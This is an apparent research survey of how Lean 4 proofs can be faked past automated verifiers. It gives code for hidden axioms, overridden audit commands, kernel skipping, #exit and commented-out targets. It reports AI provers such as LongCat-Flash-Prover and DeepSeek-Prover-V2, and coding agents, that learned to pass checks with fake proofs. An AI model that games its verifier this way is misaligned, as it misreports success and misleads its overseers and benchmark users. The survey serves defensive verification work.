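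A macro turns syntax into other syntax, which Lean then processes as if the author had typed it. If the result is a theorem, the kernel still checks it. A custom elaborator is a user-written program that determines what a piece of syntax means, and Lean runs it while processing the file. It can build terms, catch errors, print messages and change the environment.

Honest authors use both macros and custom elaborators. Macros can extend Lean's `trivial` tactic, which tries several simple ways to finish a proof. In *Lean 4 Metaprogramming*, Paulino et al. write a custom elaborator for a tactic called `suppose`, which adds a hypothesis under a chosen name and leaves the proof of that hypothesis until the end.

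### An axiom under another name

Xin and colleagues show how a macro can hide an axiom. Their file first defines a new command, `totally_safe_decl`, with the same shape as an axiom declaration: a keyword, a name and a statement. A macro then replaces the keyword with `axiom` and relabels the syntax tree to match. The file uses the new command once:

```lean
totally_safe_decl hello_world : False
```

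After that, it defines a tactic called `fake_simp` and uses it to prove a false theorem:

```lean
theorem main : 1 = 2 := by exfalso; fake_simp
```

Lean processes it in four steps:

1. The macro turns the first line into `axiom hello_world : False`, and Lean adds the axiom to the environment.
2. An `elab` command, which creates a custom elaborator, defines `fake_simp` as a tactic that finishes a proof by citing `hello_world`.
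3. In the proof of `main`, the standard tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal `1 = 2` with `False`, since anything follows from `False`.
4. `fake_simp` proves `False` from the axiom.

The kernel accepts the result, just as it accepts a proof of 2 = 5 from an openly declared false axiom.

The fake tactic only disguises the proof, because `exact hello_world` would also have worked. A prover could even add a handler for `simp` itself, so that the proof ended in a familiar tactic. But changing a tactic is not enough to prove a false statement, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. That term has to use something false, such as this axiom.

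*LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists openly declared axioms among its nine patterns, with the example `axiom cheat_axiom : False`. A filter that looks for declarations starting with `axiom` would catch that example but miss `hello_world`. Searching for the word "axiom" anywhere in the file would catch `hello_world`, because this macro's definition contains the word, but it would also reject legitimate files that use the word in a comment or run `#print axioms`.

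Even that broader search can fail. *FormalQualBench* is a benchmark of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, from the company Math Inc. Xin and colleagues report that the coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted solutions that passed `lake build` but relied on a workaround in the elaborator. One submission, for the Banach–Stone theorem, joined the strings "ax" and "iom" and had Lean elaborate the resulting declaration during compilation, so the full keyword never appeared in the source. Xin and colleagues don't say how many submissions did this, but it shows that AI agents have used the trick outside a researcher's test file.

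An axiom audit of `main` catches both versions. The environment records `hello_world` as an axiom whatever keyword the source uses, so the audit lists it. Xin and colleagues' verifier rejects `main` because `hello_world` is not one of the three standard axioms.

The other checks on the compiled file are less useful here. Comparing the type of `main` with the trusted statement reveals no difference, because the type is the ordinary statement `1 = 2`. Kernel replay alone doesn't reject the file either, since declaring an axiom is legal. In discussing a better checker, Rute mentions Wieser's proposal to give lean4checker an option that allows only the standard axioms. Rute's own fake addition has a clean axiom list but the wrong type, so a pipeline needs both an axiom audit and a comparison with the trusted statement.

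The audit should also use a program to compare axiom names. In *Cheating detection in Lean?* (Baliuka, 2023), a discussion of how someone might fake a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Jason Yuen declared a false axiom whose name looks like `propext` but has a Greek omicron in place of the "o", and used it to prove 2 + 2 = 5. The output of `#print axioms` looked normal, but Yuen pointed out that a computer can easily tell the two letters apart.

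### Changing what `theorem` does

In the discussion that Limperg started, Mario Carneiro wrote that Lean 4 makes it "really easy to just override what def or #print axioms means". The same applies to `theorem`, so a prover can leave the target theorem's text unchanged and add a handler above it that changes what Lean does with that text.

A macro or custom elaborator can replace a theorem's statement with a trivial one and keep its name. Lean then proves the trivial statement, and the file passes a text match, an axiom audit and a kernel replay. This is like the `True ↔ True` pattern in the LongCat team's list, except that the source still shows the original theorem. The substitution is visible in the theorem's compiled type.

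A handler could also turn the theorem into an axiom. The environment would then contain the right name and type, so a check that compares types would pass. But an axiom audit would list the target theorem as one of its own axioms.

A macro can also discard the theorem, and a custom elaborator can try the prover's proof and suppress the error when it fails. Either way, the file compiles without an error but the target is missing from the environment, so looking it up by its full name is enough to expose the problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists a pattern for files that add or change macros, elaborators, syntax or notation. Its description covers both bypassing normal elaboration and suppressing kernel errors.

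Only the version that suppresses an error needs a custom elaborator. Macros are enough for the others and for the hidden axiom. `fake_simp` uses `elab`, but only to run a fixed tactic, which a macro could also do. Banning `elab` while allowing macros would therefore leave most of these tricks available. The ban wouldn't reliably keep out custom elaborators either, because a macro can expand into a command that defines one.

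The altered handler can be in a different file from the theorem. Baliuka imagined a reviewer who receives a short file that proves the Riemann hypothesis by citing a result from a second file, perhaps millions of lines long. The short file imports both Mathlib and the long file. Macros and elaborators, like notation, carry over to importing files unless they are `local`, so the long file can change how Lean interprets the short one, even if the short one looks harmless. Swapping the order of the two imports doesn't prevent this.

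### Changing the audit command

According to Lean's manual page on validating proofs (version 4.32.0-rc1), users should write `#print axioms` after the theorem and check that it lists only the standard axioms. This works for people checking their own proofs. A training pipeline might automate this check by appending the command to the prover's file and reading the output.

If the prover has supplied a newer handler for the appended `#print axioms` command, Lean runs that one. That handler can print that the theorem depends on no axioms, whatever the proof contains, and a script that reads only the printed text can't distinguish this from a real report. Using the theorem's full name protects against a decoy in another namespace, but not against a changed command.

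Lean users discussed this problem in 2020, when Lean 3 was current. Shu (2020), in *Verifying proof of a particular theorem*, asked for an "unhackable" way to check that a file proves a given theorem, for example to mark homework. Bhavik Mehta described the method used by Codewars, a website that sets coding challenges:

- Codewars keeps a separate check file that the student can't edit.
- The check file states the theorem again and proves it by citing the student's result by name.
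- It then runs `#print axioms` on the theorem.

Mehta didn't know of a convincing way around this. Donald Sebastian Leung replied that a student could in principle redefine the notation for `#print axioms`. The separate file doesn't prevent this, because it has to import the student's file to cite the result, and the import brings the redefinition with it. The import could also bring in notation that changes the restated theorem. Leung didn't report that anyone had cheated this way. He said Proving for Fun, a similar site whose setup Codewars had adapted, instead inspected the output of a separate program called leanchecker.

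Any other check that runs inside the submitted file has the same weakness. In Limperg's discussion, Scott Morrison suggested a `#replay` command that would let users recheck their proofs while working in Lean. Carneiro replied, "assuming it's not overridden". The prover's text comes before any stricter commands a pipeline appends, so it can change what they do.

The remedy is to run the check from outside the file. In Baliuka's discussion, Wieser recommended loading the file from another Lean program and extracting the proof there, without relying on the file's syntax. That program can look up the target theorem in the compiled declarations and follow its dependencies, and a new handler for `#print axioms` doesn't affect it. Code that runs during elaboration can also read and write files and start other programs, so the pipeline has to keep the checker where that code can't tamper with it,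 for example by using a sandbox.

Rute wanted to avoid both the command and `Lean.collectAxioms`, the library function that collects a theorem's axioms, because he regarded them as user-interface code that might contain bugs. Such bugs are a separate problem from tampering. Calling the function from an outside program avoids the prover's handlers, but any bug that makes the function omit an axiom will still affect the result.

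### Declarations that the kernel never checked

A custom elaborator can also add a declaration to the environment without sending it to the kernel. A macro can't do this itself, because it only returns syntax. Limperg used this method to add the theorem `falso`, whose stored proof of `False` is the proposition `False` itself. This is a type error because a proof of `False` must have type `False`, but the proposition has type `Prop`, the type of all propositions.

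An axiom audit misses the error because Limperg had recorded `falso` as a theorem with a proof that cites no axiom.

Lean 3 offered less opportunity to add declarations without a kernel check. According to Carneiro, its environment was a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed interface, whereas in Lean 4 it is ordinary Lean data. Arthur Adjedj argued in the same discussion that users should be able to add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Wieser saw a reason to keep the unchecked route, since it lets users save an environment and reload it without rechecking every proof. Carneiro added that an honest author would almost never bypass the kernel by accident, because doing so takes a very low-level interface that nobody uses in practice. Training can, however, push a prover toward unusual routes if they earn reward.

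The route still existed in 2026. Xin and colleagues reproduce an example from lean4checker's test suite that calls one of Lean's functions for adding declarations, with kernel checking turned off. The example adds a theorem named `false` whose statement is `False`. Their verifier accepts it because, for speed, it assumes that the kernel has already checked everything in the environment.

They defend this choice with a sample of 1,000 requests from users of their service. They found no case where their verifier wrongly accepted a proof rejected by SafeVerify or Comparator, two slower tools that replay proofs. But they describe their users as cooperative and recommend a stricter checker for adversarial code. The sample is therefore weak evidence of what a prover would do if this verifier determined its reward.

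Kernel replay catches the fake theorem because it sends the stored statement and proof to the kernel without running the file's own code. Morrison's prototype, ready within a day of Limperg's post, rejected `falso` with an error saying that the proof had type `Prop` instead of the expected `False`.

Checking from within Lean proved less reliable. Wieser wrote a command that tested whether a stored proof matched its statement, and Kyle Miller improved it. Miller then found that circular dependencies between declarations in the environment could defeat even the improved version. Replay prevents this because the kernel accepts declarations one at a time, and each can refer only to those already accepted.

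The first public version of lean4checker, released three days after Limperg's post, skipped constructors, the basic terms from which Lean builds the elements of a type. `False` has no constructors, which is why nobody can prove it. Carneiro added a fake one directly to the environment, and the tool accepted the file. Morrison explained that another file could then have imported the constructor and used it in a proof that the tool would also accept. Morrison fixed this the same day by making the tool compare every stored constructor with the ones the kernel generates from the type's definition.

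## Switching off checks and ending the file early

Limperg got `falso` past the kernel only by writing a command that changed the environment directly. Stopping Lean from checking a theorem takes much less effort. A prover can set an option, add a modifier such as `unsafe`, or end the file before the theorem begins. These methods don't alter what the statement means, so there is no fake definition or instance for a reviewer to find.

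### What options can change

The `set_option` command changes a setting until the end of the enclosing section, namespace or file. If `in` follows the value, the change applies only to the next command. The change doesn't carry over to files that import this one.

*Options*, a third-party list of the settings in Lean and Mathlib, has several hundred entries in a copy from June 2026. It doesn't give the Lean version that introduced each one. Most only control tracing or style warnings, and few would help a prover cheat:

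| Effect | Options, with defaults | What a prover could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the kernel | `debug.skipKernelTC` (false) | Lean accepts a proof term that the kernel would reject |
| Replaces proofs with `sorry` | `debug.byAsSorry`, `debug.proofAsSorry`, `debug.terminalTacticsAsSorry` (all false) | A failing proof compiles, but with a warning |
| Silences the `sorry` warning | `warn.sorry` (true) | An unfinished proof compiles without a warning |
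| Changes how Lean interprets a statement | `autoImplicit` (true), `deprecated.oldSectionVars` (false) | The statement gains variables or hypotheses |
| Changes only the display | `pp.all`, `pp.notation`, `pp.maxSteps` and many others | Printed output misleads a reviewer |
| Sets resource limits | `maxHeartbeats` (200,000), `maxRecDepth` (512) | Lean spends longer on a proof |

Changing resource limits does not affect correctness. `maxHeartbeats` stops a command after a set amount of memory allocation, and people with long proofs often raise it. At worst, a higher limit makes a file slow, which the pipeline's own timeout handles.

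Display options don't affect the compiled theorem either, but they can mislead a person who relies on printed output. The option `pp.maxSteps` limits how many parts of a term Lean prints before abbreviating the rest, and its default is 5,000. A very low value would hide most of a long statement. Printing the theorem again from a fresh file avoids the problem.

### Hiding an unfinished proof

Lean gives a warning, not an error, when a proof uses `sorry`, so a compile check has to look for that warning. `set_option warn.sorry false` turns the warning off, and a file whose entire proof is `sorry` then passes the check.

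Two debugging options let the prover avoid writing `sorry` in the file. `debug.byAsSorry` replaces every tactic proof of a proposition with `sorry`, and `debug.proofAsSorry` does the same to the proof of every theorem. The tactics in the file then only have to parse. Lean should still warn about these declarations because they contain `sorry`, so the prover would also have to turn off `warn.sorry`. A plain text search for "sorry" would then catch the file, since that option's name contains the word.

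The option to silence the warning is recent. In March 2025, Dillies (2025), in *Silent sorry*, asked for a way to build unfinished projects without hundreds of `sorry` warnings burying the useful ones. Tomas Skrivan replied that Lean seemed to have no such option and shared his workaround, which includes these two lines:

```lean
axiom silentSorryAxiom {P : Sort _} : P
macro (priority:=high) "sorry" : term => `(silentSorryAxiom)
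```

The first line declares an axiom that proves anything. The second makes `sorry` stand for that axiom, so Lean no longer treats the proof as unfinished. Skrivan wrote this for his own convenience, but a prover could use the same lines to fake a proof.

In the same discussion, Kyle Miller suggested adding an option to Lean itself to turn the warning off. He also asked whether it might break grading scripts whose authors hadn't expected students to be able to do that. A reward function that relies on the warning has the same weakness. Kevin Buzzard was still requesting the option in June 2025, so Lean must have added it between then and June 2026. A prover running on Lean 4.15, the version the LongCat team used, would have needed something like Skrivan's macro.

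An axiom audit catches all of this. Mario Carneiro wrote an extension that filtered out the `sorry` warnings and tried it on Buzzard's unfinished formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The warnings disappeared from the build, but the project's `#print axioms` command still listed `sorryAx`. With Skrivan's macro, an audit would list `silentSorryAxiom` instead.

Developers have probably run into simpler versions of this problem. Rute mentions that AI developers occasionally post about their surprise that `sorry` has synonyms, and he presumes they found out when their training collapsed.

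### Skipping the kernel

The option `debug.skipKernelTC`, introduced in 2024, lets Lean add declarations to the environment without type-checking them in the kernel. According to its description, the option may compromise soundness, and Lean's manual page on validating proofs gives it as an example of code that "clearly only serves to circumvent the system". In 2023, Arthur Adjedj had asked whether an option could switch off one of Lean's restrictions on type definitions, and Buzzard had replied that surely no option would make a proof of `False` possible.

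The option also has a legitimate use in finding out why a proof is slow. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, reported a proof that took seconds in older versions of Lean but about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 on. Thomas Zhu found that the proof finished immediately with the kernel check off, but warned that the option can let false proofs through.

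Skipping the kernel makes a difference only if something produces an ill-typed term, meaning one that breaks Lean's typing rules, and the elaborator doesn't notice. If a prover sets the option and then writes an ordinary wrong proof, its tactics fail and Lean still reports the error. The elaborator does a lot of its own checking, and tactics normally produce correct terms.

A bug in a tactic could produce an invalid proof by accident. A prover could also write a tactic that does so on purpose, for example by returning the nonsense proof of `False` that Limperg stored. The kernel would normally reject the theorem, but with the kernel check off, Lean adds it to the environment as usual.

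The tactic `decide` may offer an easier way to fake a proof, without a custom tactic. It proves a claim by evaluating it, and its `+kernel` setting leaves the evaluation to the kernel. If Lean skips the kernel, a false claim may be accepted because nothing evaluates it. This is inferred from the tactic's documentation and has not been tested.

In May 2025 Rute predicted that if a prover discovered `debug.skipKernelTC` during reinforcement learning, its training would quickly collapse, and that outsiders wouldn't hear about it because the developers wouldn't release such a broken model. That October, in *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) described a version that would be harder to notice. A model that receives feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed in the kernel might disable the kernel to make the proof pass. If this happened rarely enough, the developers might never find out.

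Both of these are hypothetical. Rute doesn't name a model that has learned to disable the kernel, and none of the nine patterns in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* involves changing an option. But this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers have little reason to publish failed training runs.

A prover could also learn to switch off the kernel check by training on correct proofs. RexWang's theorem is true, but a pipeline with a 60-second limit would accept the proof only with the kernel check off. Training would then reinforce the `set_option` line because it saves time. The prover might keep using that line in files where the kernel would have found an error.

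Kernel replay catches an ill-typed proof because it runs in a fresh process, where the file's `set_option` line has no effect. The other checks on the compiled file miss it, because the statement matches the trusted one and an ill-typed proof doesn't need an extra axiom.

### The `unsafe` and `partial` modifiers

Lean normally requires recursive definitions to terminate. Proofs are terms too, so this requirement also rules out circular proofs, which cite the claim they are meant to prove. Marking a definition `unsafe` turns the requirement off for it.

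*LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives an example based on Putnam problem B3. The fake file declares two unsafe definitions:

1. `solve_set_condition` takes a set S that meets the problem's conditions and concludes that S contains every positive integer. Its proof cites `putnam_2025_b3`, the target.
2. `putnam_2025_b3` has the original statement, but the file declares it with `unsafe def` instead of `theorem`. Its proof hands the hard part to `solve_set_condition`.

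Each definition relies on the other, which Lean allows only inside a `mutual` block, and neither contains any number theory. The proof would run forever if executed as a program, but it passes type checking because the term has the right type at every step.

A check that compares only the two compiled types would therefore accept it. An axiom audit finds no extra axiom, and kernel replay gives no reason to reject the file, because Lean allows circular unsafe definitions. The trusted statement belongs to a theorem and the submitted one to an unsafe definition, so a comparison tool has to check the kind of declaration as well as the type. A text match catches the change if it includes the word `theorem`, but not if it starts from the theorem's name.

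The prover also can't turn the fake into a real theorem, because Lean doesn't let ordinary theorems refer to unsafe definitions. This submission would therefore fail on Codewars, whose check file refers to the student's result.

The `partial` modifier also allows functions that may never finish, but it is less useful for faking proofs. Lean accepts a partial function only if it can already show that the function's result type has an element. An element of a proposition is a proof, so the prover would need a proof first.

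Partial functions do cause trouble when the task is to write a program. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss imagined a homework exercise to write a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. A student could prove that a correct function exists without constructing one, then define a partial function of the required type that loops forever. Its type guarantees a correct answer, but the program never returns one. GasStationManager, the developer of SafeVerify, judges programs as well as proofs and bans `partial` and `unsafe` in submitted files.

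Banning `unsafe` doesn't prevent tricks that use custom elaborators. Some of Lean's own functions are marked `unsafe`, but according to Lean's manual page, the marker is unrelated to whether someone can use them dishonestly.

### Ending the file with `#exit`

The command `#exit` tells Lean to stop processing the file. People use it while working on a long file, to ignore everything below a certain point. In the example from *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the fake file puts it directly above the target:

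```lean
import Mathlib
open Finset
#exit
-- the original theorem follows here, word for word
```

If the prover puts `#exit` just before the theorem, Lean imports Mathlib, opens the namespace and stops. It never parses the theorem, so the prover could write any proof below `#exit`, or none, and the text there doesn't even have to be valid Lean.

Lean gives a warning but no error when `#exit` ends a file early. Buzzard posted a build log in Dillies's discussion from a project where two files had `#exit` as their first command. Lean printed the warning "using 'exit' to interrupt Lean" for each file, and the log ends with "Build completed successfully".

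A compile check accepts such a file because it looks for errors and for warnings of an unfinished proof, and this warning is neither. A text match also accepts it because the file contains the theorem's exact original wording. Passing both checks doesn't show that Lean accepted the theorem, since Lean accepted only the part of the file above it.

An axiom audit can fail in the same way if the pipeline appends `#print axioms` to the end of the file. Lean stops at `#exit` before it reaches the command, so it prints nothing, and a script that only searches for forbidden axioms will find none. The script should require a report that names the target theorem, although the prover could still fake that report with a handler above `#exit`.

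Treating warnings as errors would catch a plain `#exit`, unless the file can turn this setting off. In *importing file with `#exit` in*, Buzzard (2022) found that importing a file that contained only `#exit` gave an error in his project. Carneiro suggested putting `set_option warningAsError false` above the `#exit`. A prover can add that line too, so a pipeline shouldn't rely on this option. Lean's build tool, Lake, has a flag, `--wfail`, that makes the build fail on any warning. According to the 4.11.0 release notes in The Lean Language Reference, it is equivalent to the then-new setting `--fail-level=warning`. Because the flag belongs to Lake, a `set_option` line in the file doesn't turn it off.

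The cost is that the pipeline would also reject honest proofs with a redundant step, which is why Zhang and colleagues ignore warnings. Rejecting only the `#exit` warning would avoid this. A prover that can write custom elaborators has a way around that as well. In reply to Buzzard, James Gallicchio suggested a replacement for `#exit`:

```lean
elab "#stop" command* : command => do
  return
```

This defines a command, `#stop`, that takes all the commands after it as input and does nothing with them. The text below it has to parse, which the target theorem already does. The definition produces no warning, and the file doesn't contain `#exit`. If the pipeline appends `#print axioms`, `#stop` takes that as input too.

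### Putting the theorem in a comment

Lean ignores everything between `/-` and `-/`. A prover that returns the whole file can put these marks around the target theorem, and a text match that doesn't account for comments will still find the theorem's wording. Lean comments can be nested, so a comment inside the theorem doesn't end the outer one early. The prover could also put the theorem's text inside a string, with the same result.

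This works even in some pipelines that paste the trusted theorem statement between a preamble and a proof, both written by the prover. The prover can end the preamble with `/-` and start the proof with `-/`. The assembled file then contains the right theorem in the right place, but inside a comment.

Unlike `#exit`, commenting out the theorem produces no warning, so a build with `--wfail` succeeds. But Lean still processes the rest of the file, so if the pipeline appends `#print axioms` with the target's full name, Lean reports that it can't find the theorem.

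### When the theorem is missing

Kernel replay doesn't catch a theorem that was never compiled. If the prover wrote only `#exit` followed by the theorem, replay has no new declarations to check and finishes without an error. If the prover also wrote correct lemmas before `#exit`, replay confirms only those lemmas. A stricter replay or a second kernel doesn't help, because the theorem is still missing from the compiled file.

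The pipeline has to look up the target theorem by its full name instead, from outside the file. This catches a missing theorem whether the prover used `#exit`, `#stop` or a comment to skip it. It also catches theorems that are missing for other reasons, such as the Lean bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited.

A prover can use a decoy to get a fake past both a text match and a name lookup. A text match normally rejects the `True ↔ True` fake from the LongCat team's list because the original wording is gone, but the prover can put the original theorem back inside a comment or below an `#exit`. The compiled theorem also has the right name, a valid proof and a clean axiom list. Comparing the compiled statement with the trusted one exposes the fake, because the compiled statement is still `True ↔ True`.

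## What provers have done in training and evaluation

People wrote most of the fake proofs described so far, usually to warn other Lean users. There is less evidence about what provers do when nobody asks them to cheat. The most detailed evidence comes from a training run in which a prover learned to fake most of its proofs.

### The LongCat-Flash-Prover run

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (March 2026) describes a Meituan prover with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active at a time. During training, the prover could compile a draft in Lean, read the errors and try again. Two checks determined the reward: a server compiled the file, and a consistency check tested whether the target theorem still had its original definition. The prover could edit everything above the theorem, and could add imports, `open` lines, lemmas and instances there.

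Around the 80th training step, the pass rate on the training problems surged. The team investigated and found that the prover was using the editable context to cheat. The two checks came from an existing open-source evaluation pipeline, so the team treats this as a flaw in evaluation as well as training. A benchmark using the same checks would count the same fake proofs as solved problems.

Cheating can spread so quickly partly because the training method, a variant of GRPO, reinforces rare successes most strongly. Once nearly every attempt passes, all the attempts at a theorem score about the same, so honest proofs have no advantage over fake ones and training does not bring them back.

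The team responded by adding a syntax-tree check to the reward and resuming training from step 80. To measure the difference, they had two versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training cases. The hacking model came from step 100 of the original run, and the fixed model came from step 96 of the resumed run.

| Files that pass | Hacking model (step 100) | Fixed model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
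| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compilation and target consistency | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Both of these and the syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |
| Share of accepted files that the syntax-tree check rejects | 713 of 999 (71.4%) | 203 of 702 (28.9%) |

The hacking model scored almost perfectly under the original reward, but the syntax-tree check rejected more than two-thirds of its apparent successes. The consistency check rejected only 4 of the model's 1,003 compiled files, which is unsurprising because the original reward had trained the model to pass this check.

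The fixed model also has more proofs that pass all three checks, 499 against 286. The hacking model may have become worse at mathematics, or it may have been able to prove more of the problems honestly but received no extra reward for doing so. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out the model at step 80, before the two runs split.

### Nine patterns of cheating

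The LongCat team sorted the cheating into nine patterns:

1. replacing the target theorem's statement with a trivial one under the same name;
2. ending the file with `#exit` before Lean reaches the theorem;
3. introducing unproved assumptions with `axiom` or with `opaque`, which declares a constant whose value Lean hides;
4. adding or changing macros, elaborators, syntax or notation;
5. using `unsafe` or `partial` to get around Lean's safety checks;
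6. adding variables or hypotheses with `variable`;
7. redefining a name that the statement uses;
8. adding a local instance that changes what a symbol means;
9. changing a definition supplied with the problem.

The team found these patterns by analysing the syntax trees of benchmark problems and of proofs from the hacking model, so the categories come from real output. The code examples printed beside them are weaker evidence, because the team calls them demonstrations and builds them all on Putnam problem B3.

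Some of these demonstrations also change the problem to suit the trick. The original statement contains neither `pow` nor `year`, so the two examples that redefine those names had to reword it, and the `pow` example adds `_hijacked` to the theorem's name. The consistency check should have rejected either file if the prover had submitted it for the original problem. These examples show how a trick works on a suitable problem, but they aren't evidence that the prover wrote this code.

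The team also doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so the 713 rejected files could consist mostly of one trick or be spread across all nine. Openly replacing the statement was probably rare by step 100, because the consistency check should catch it and rejected only four compiled files. The model had probably also found at least one trick that works on almost any theorem, because it passed 97.9% of its cases. A false axiom or an `#exit` line would work that widely because neither needs any mathematics, whereas a fake divisibility instance helps only with problems about divisibility.

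Some of Meituan's published prompts include rules against cheating. The prompt for completing a proof from a sketch forbids `sorry` and any change to the target theorem. Another prompt, for a search that breaks a theorem into a tree of lemmas, forbids new axioms and false helper lemmas, and lets the model report that the theorem is unprovable. To save space, this search presents lemmas the model has already proved as axioms, which the model may cite. The ordinary prompt for writing a proof has none of these rules. The team doesn't say which prompts it was using when the pass rate surged, so the run doesn't show whether such instructions work.

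### How reliable the LongCat counts are

The team developed the syntax-tree check themselves and used it both to repair the reward and to measure the result. The check might reject a valid proof, such as one that defines harmless notation for its own lemmas, and it might accept a fake proof that its rules don't cover.

Any fakes this check misses would mainly inflate the fixed model's score, because the repaired reward trained only that model to pass the check. The gap between 499 and 286 may therefore overstate the fixed model's advantage. Comparing the compiled theorems from both models with the trusted statements would be a more independent test.

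It is also unclear whether the 203 rejected files from the fixed model contained cheating. Training resumed from step 80, around the time of the surge, so the model may already have learned some cheating that the remaining 16 steps didn't remove. Or the check may have rejected honest proofs.

For a rough estimate of how much such errors could matter, suppose all 203 of those files were honest, so that the check rejects 28.9% of honest proofs. If it rejected the hacking model's honest proofs at the same rate, the 286 files it accepted would imply about 402 honest proofs. The other 597 of the 999 files, or about 60%, would still be fakes. The rate of false rejections could be higher for the hacking model, which had no incentive to avoid harmless code that the check rejects. But false rejections can't easily explain why the hacking model passed the first two checks on 97.6% of cases while the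 fixed model, with almost as much training, passed them on 68.6%.

The hacking model was also trained for 20 steps after the runs split, and the fixed model for only 16. Those four extra steps probably don't account for such a large gap, although the pass rate was changing quickly at the time. All 1,024 cases came from the training data, so the counts don't show how often either model would cheat on new problems.

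The run is strong evidence that a prover can learn to cheat on a large scale when its reward allows it, but much weaker evidence about which tricks provers tend to use or how often other provers would do the same.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and `apply?`

A year earlier, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had produced fake proofs without changing the statement or the text above it. The proofs relied on a bug in how Lean reported unfinished proofs.

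In each round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward for each proof that Lean verified. This produced 8,192 proofs per round, too many for people to read. The paper reports that the largest model solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems, and it prints two of the proofs in an appendix.

On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial without it. He posted this in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion among Lean users that Jiang (2025) had started the day before. People use `apply?` while writing a proof to search the library for results that might prove the current goal. If no suggestion finishes the goal, `apply?` closes it with `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0, which the DeepSeek team used for its evaluations, sometimes omitted the usual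 `sorry` warning.

Other users soon confirmed the problem. Marco Dos Santos ran the first printed proof through Kimina Lean Server, which reported that it relied on `sorry`. Pietro Monticone found that both proofs were incomplete in Lean 4.9.0, and that one of them contained another error just before `apply?`. He also found an incomplete proof among the team's released solutions to MiniF2F. Deming Xu searched the text of those files and found no other use of `apply?`, so the effect on the MiniF2F score was small. The PutnamBench score was more doubtful, and those proofs weren't yet public. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had publicly raised concerns about them.

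The users disagreed about what had gone wrong. Auguste Poiroux suggested that the model might have learned to bury error messages under the many suggestions that `apply?` prints. He later found that the tool he was testing printed every message. For the MiniF2F proof, Lean 4.9.0 didn't print the `sorry` warning, but Lean 4.18.0 did. Rute first presented the case as an AI agent exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot replied that DeepSeek's pipeline was mainly at fault, since it hadn't checked that the kernel accepted the proof.

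Thomas Zhu thought the trick was easy to discover, since a model only has to write `apply?` once to be rewarded for it. Rute wondered why the model hadn't used it more often, if it could solve everything. A likely reason is that the warning disappeared only under certain conditions. Both printed proofs contain `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a possibly infinite set to a natural number. Aaron Liu explained that this function adds an extra universe parameter (a variable for a level in Lean's hierarchy of types), which could cause Lean to misbehave. The trick would then work only in some proofs, whereas an `#exit` line works almost anywhere.

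This may also be why nobody noticed a sudden jump in DeepSeek's pass rate. The LongCat team found its problem because the pass rate rose sharply, but Wang found DeepSeek's by reading two proofs. A prover that cheats occasionally can improve its score without an obvious sign in the training curves.

The discussion also uncovered a separate bug in the axiom audit. In Lean 4.19.0-rc3, a test version, Xu compiled a theorem that stated `False`, with `sorry` as its proof and an unused universe parameter. Lean printed an error about the parameter, but `#print axioms` reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. When Xu tried to cite the theorem in another proof, the kernel reported an unknown constant. Lean 4.18.0 listed `sorryAx` correctly. DeepSeek's prover, which used Lean 4.9.0, can't have relied on this bug, but it is another reason to look up the theorem itself as well as its axioms.

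### An audit of later DeepSeek proofs

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026) measured how often the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced such proofs on PutnamBench, with plain sampling and with tree search. In plain sampling, the model wrote each proof from scratch. In tree search, it also proposed intermediate steps, and the search favoured branches that had earned higher rewards, which were given partly for proofs that compiled.

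The researchers added `#print axioms` to every compiled proof and ran Lean again. They removed any proof that depended on `sorryAx`, whether or not it contained `apply?`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
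| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit removed 31% to 44% of the apparent solutions. With plain sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts produced five more apparent solutions, but only one more that survived the audit. More attempts give a prover more chances to find a fake as well as a real proof.

Tree search produced more fakes than plain sampling, but also more proofs that passed the audit. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the proofs from tree search and 44% of those from plain sampling. The researchers don't attribute the extra fakes to the search itself. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

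It is also unclear how these proofs got past the first check. The researchers used Lean 4.15.0, and Niels Voss recalled in a later discussion of trust in Lean proofs that Lean 4.13.0 had accidentally fixed the missing warning. They also used Kimina Lean Server, which had correctly flagged one of DeepSeek's printed proofs in 2025. They confirmed that proofs with the known `apply?` pattern still depended on `sorryAx` in their version of Lean, but that doesn't explain why the server didn't report the `sorry`. The audit's case against the removed proofs doesn't depend on the answer, because Lean listed `sorryAx` for each of them.

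### Provers without known fakes

The same audit checked every compiled proof from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, on four benchmarks and found none that depended on `sorryAx`. DeepSeek's model sometimes tried the `apply?` pattern on the other three benchmarks, but none of those attempts produced a fake proof that compiled.

*ProofGate*, an audit of proofs that prover teams have released, checked 635 MiniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. It found no `sorry` and no added axioms apart from those that come with trusting Lean's compiler. This is hard to reconcile with the incomplete proof that Monticone found in DeepSeek's release. DeepSeek may have replaced the file before the audit, but that is a guess.

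Released proofs are also a favourable sample, because the provers' developers have already filtered them. An axiom audit can't detect tricks that change the statement, such as the fake divisibility instance.

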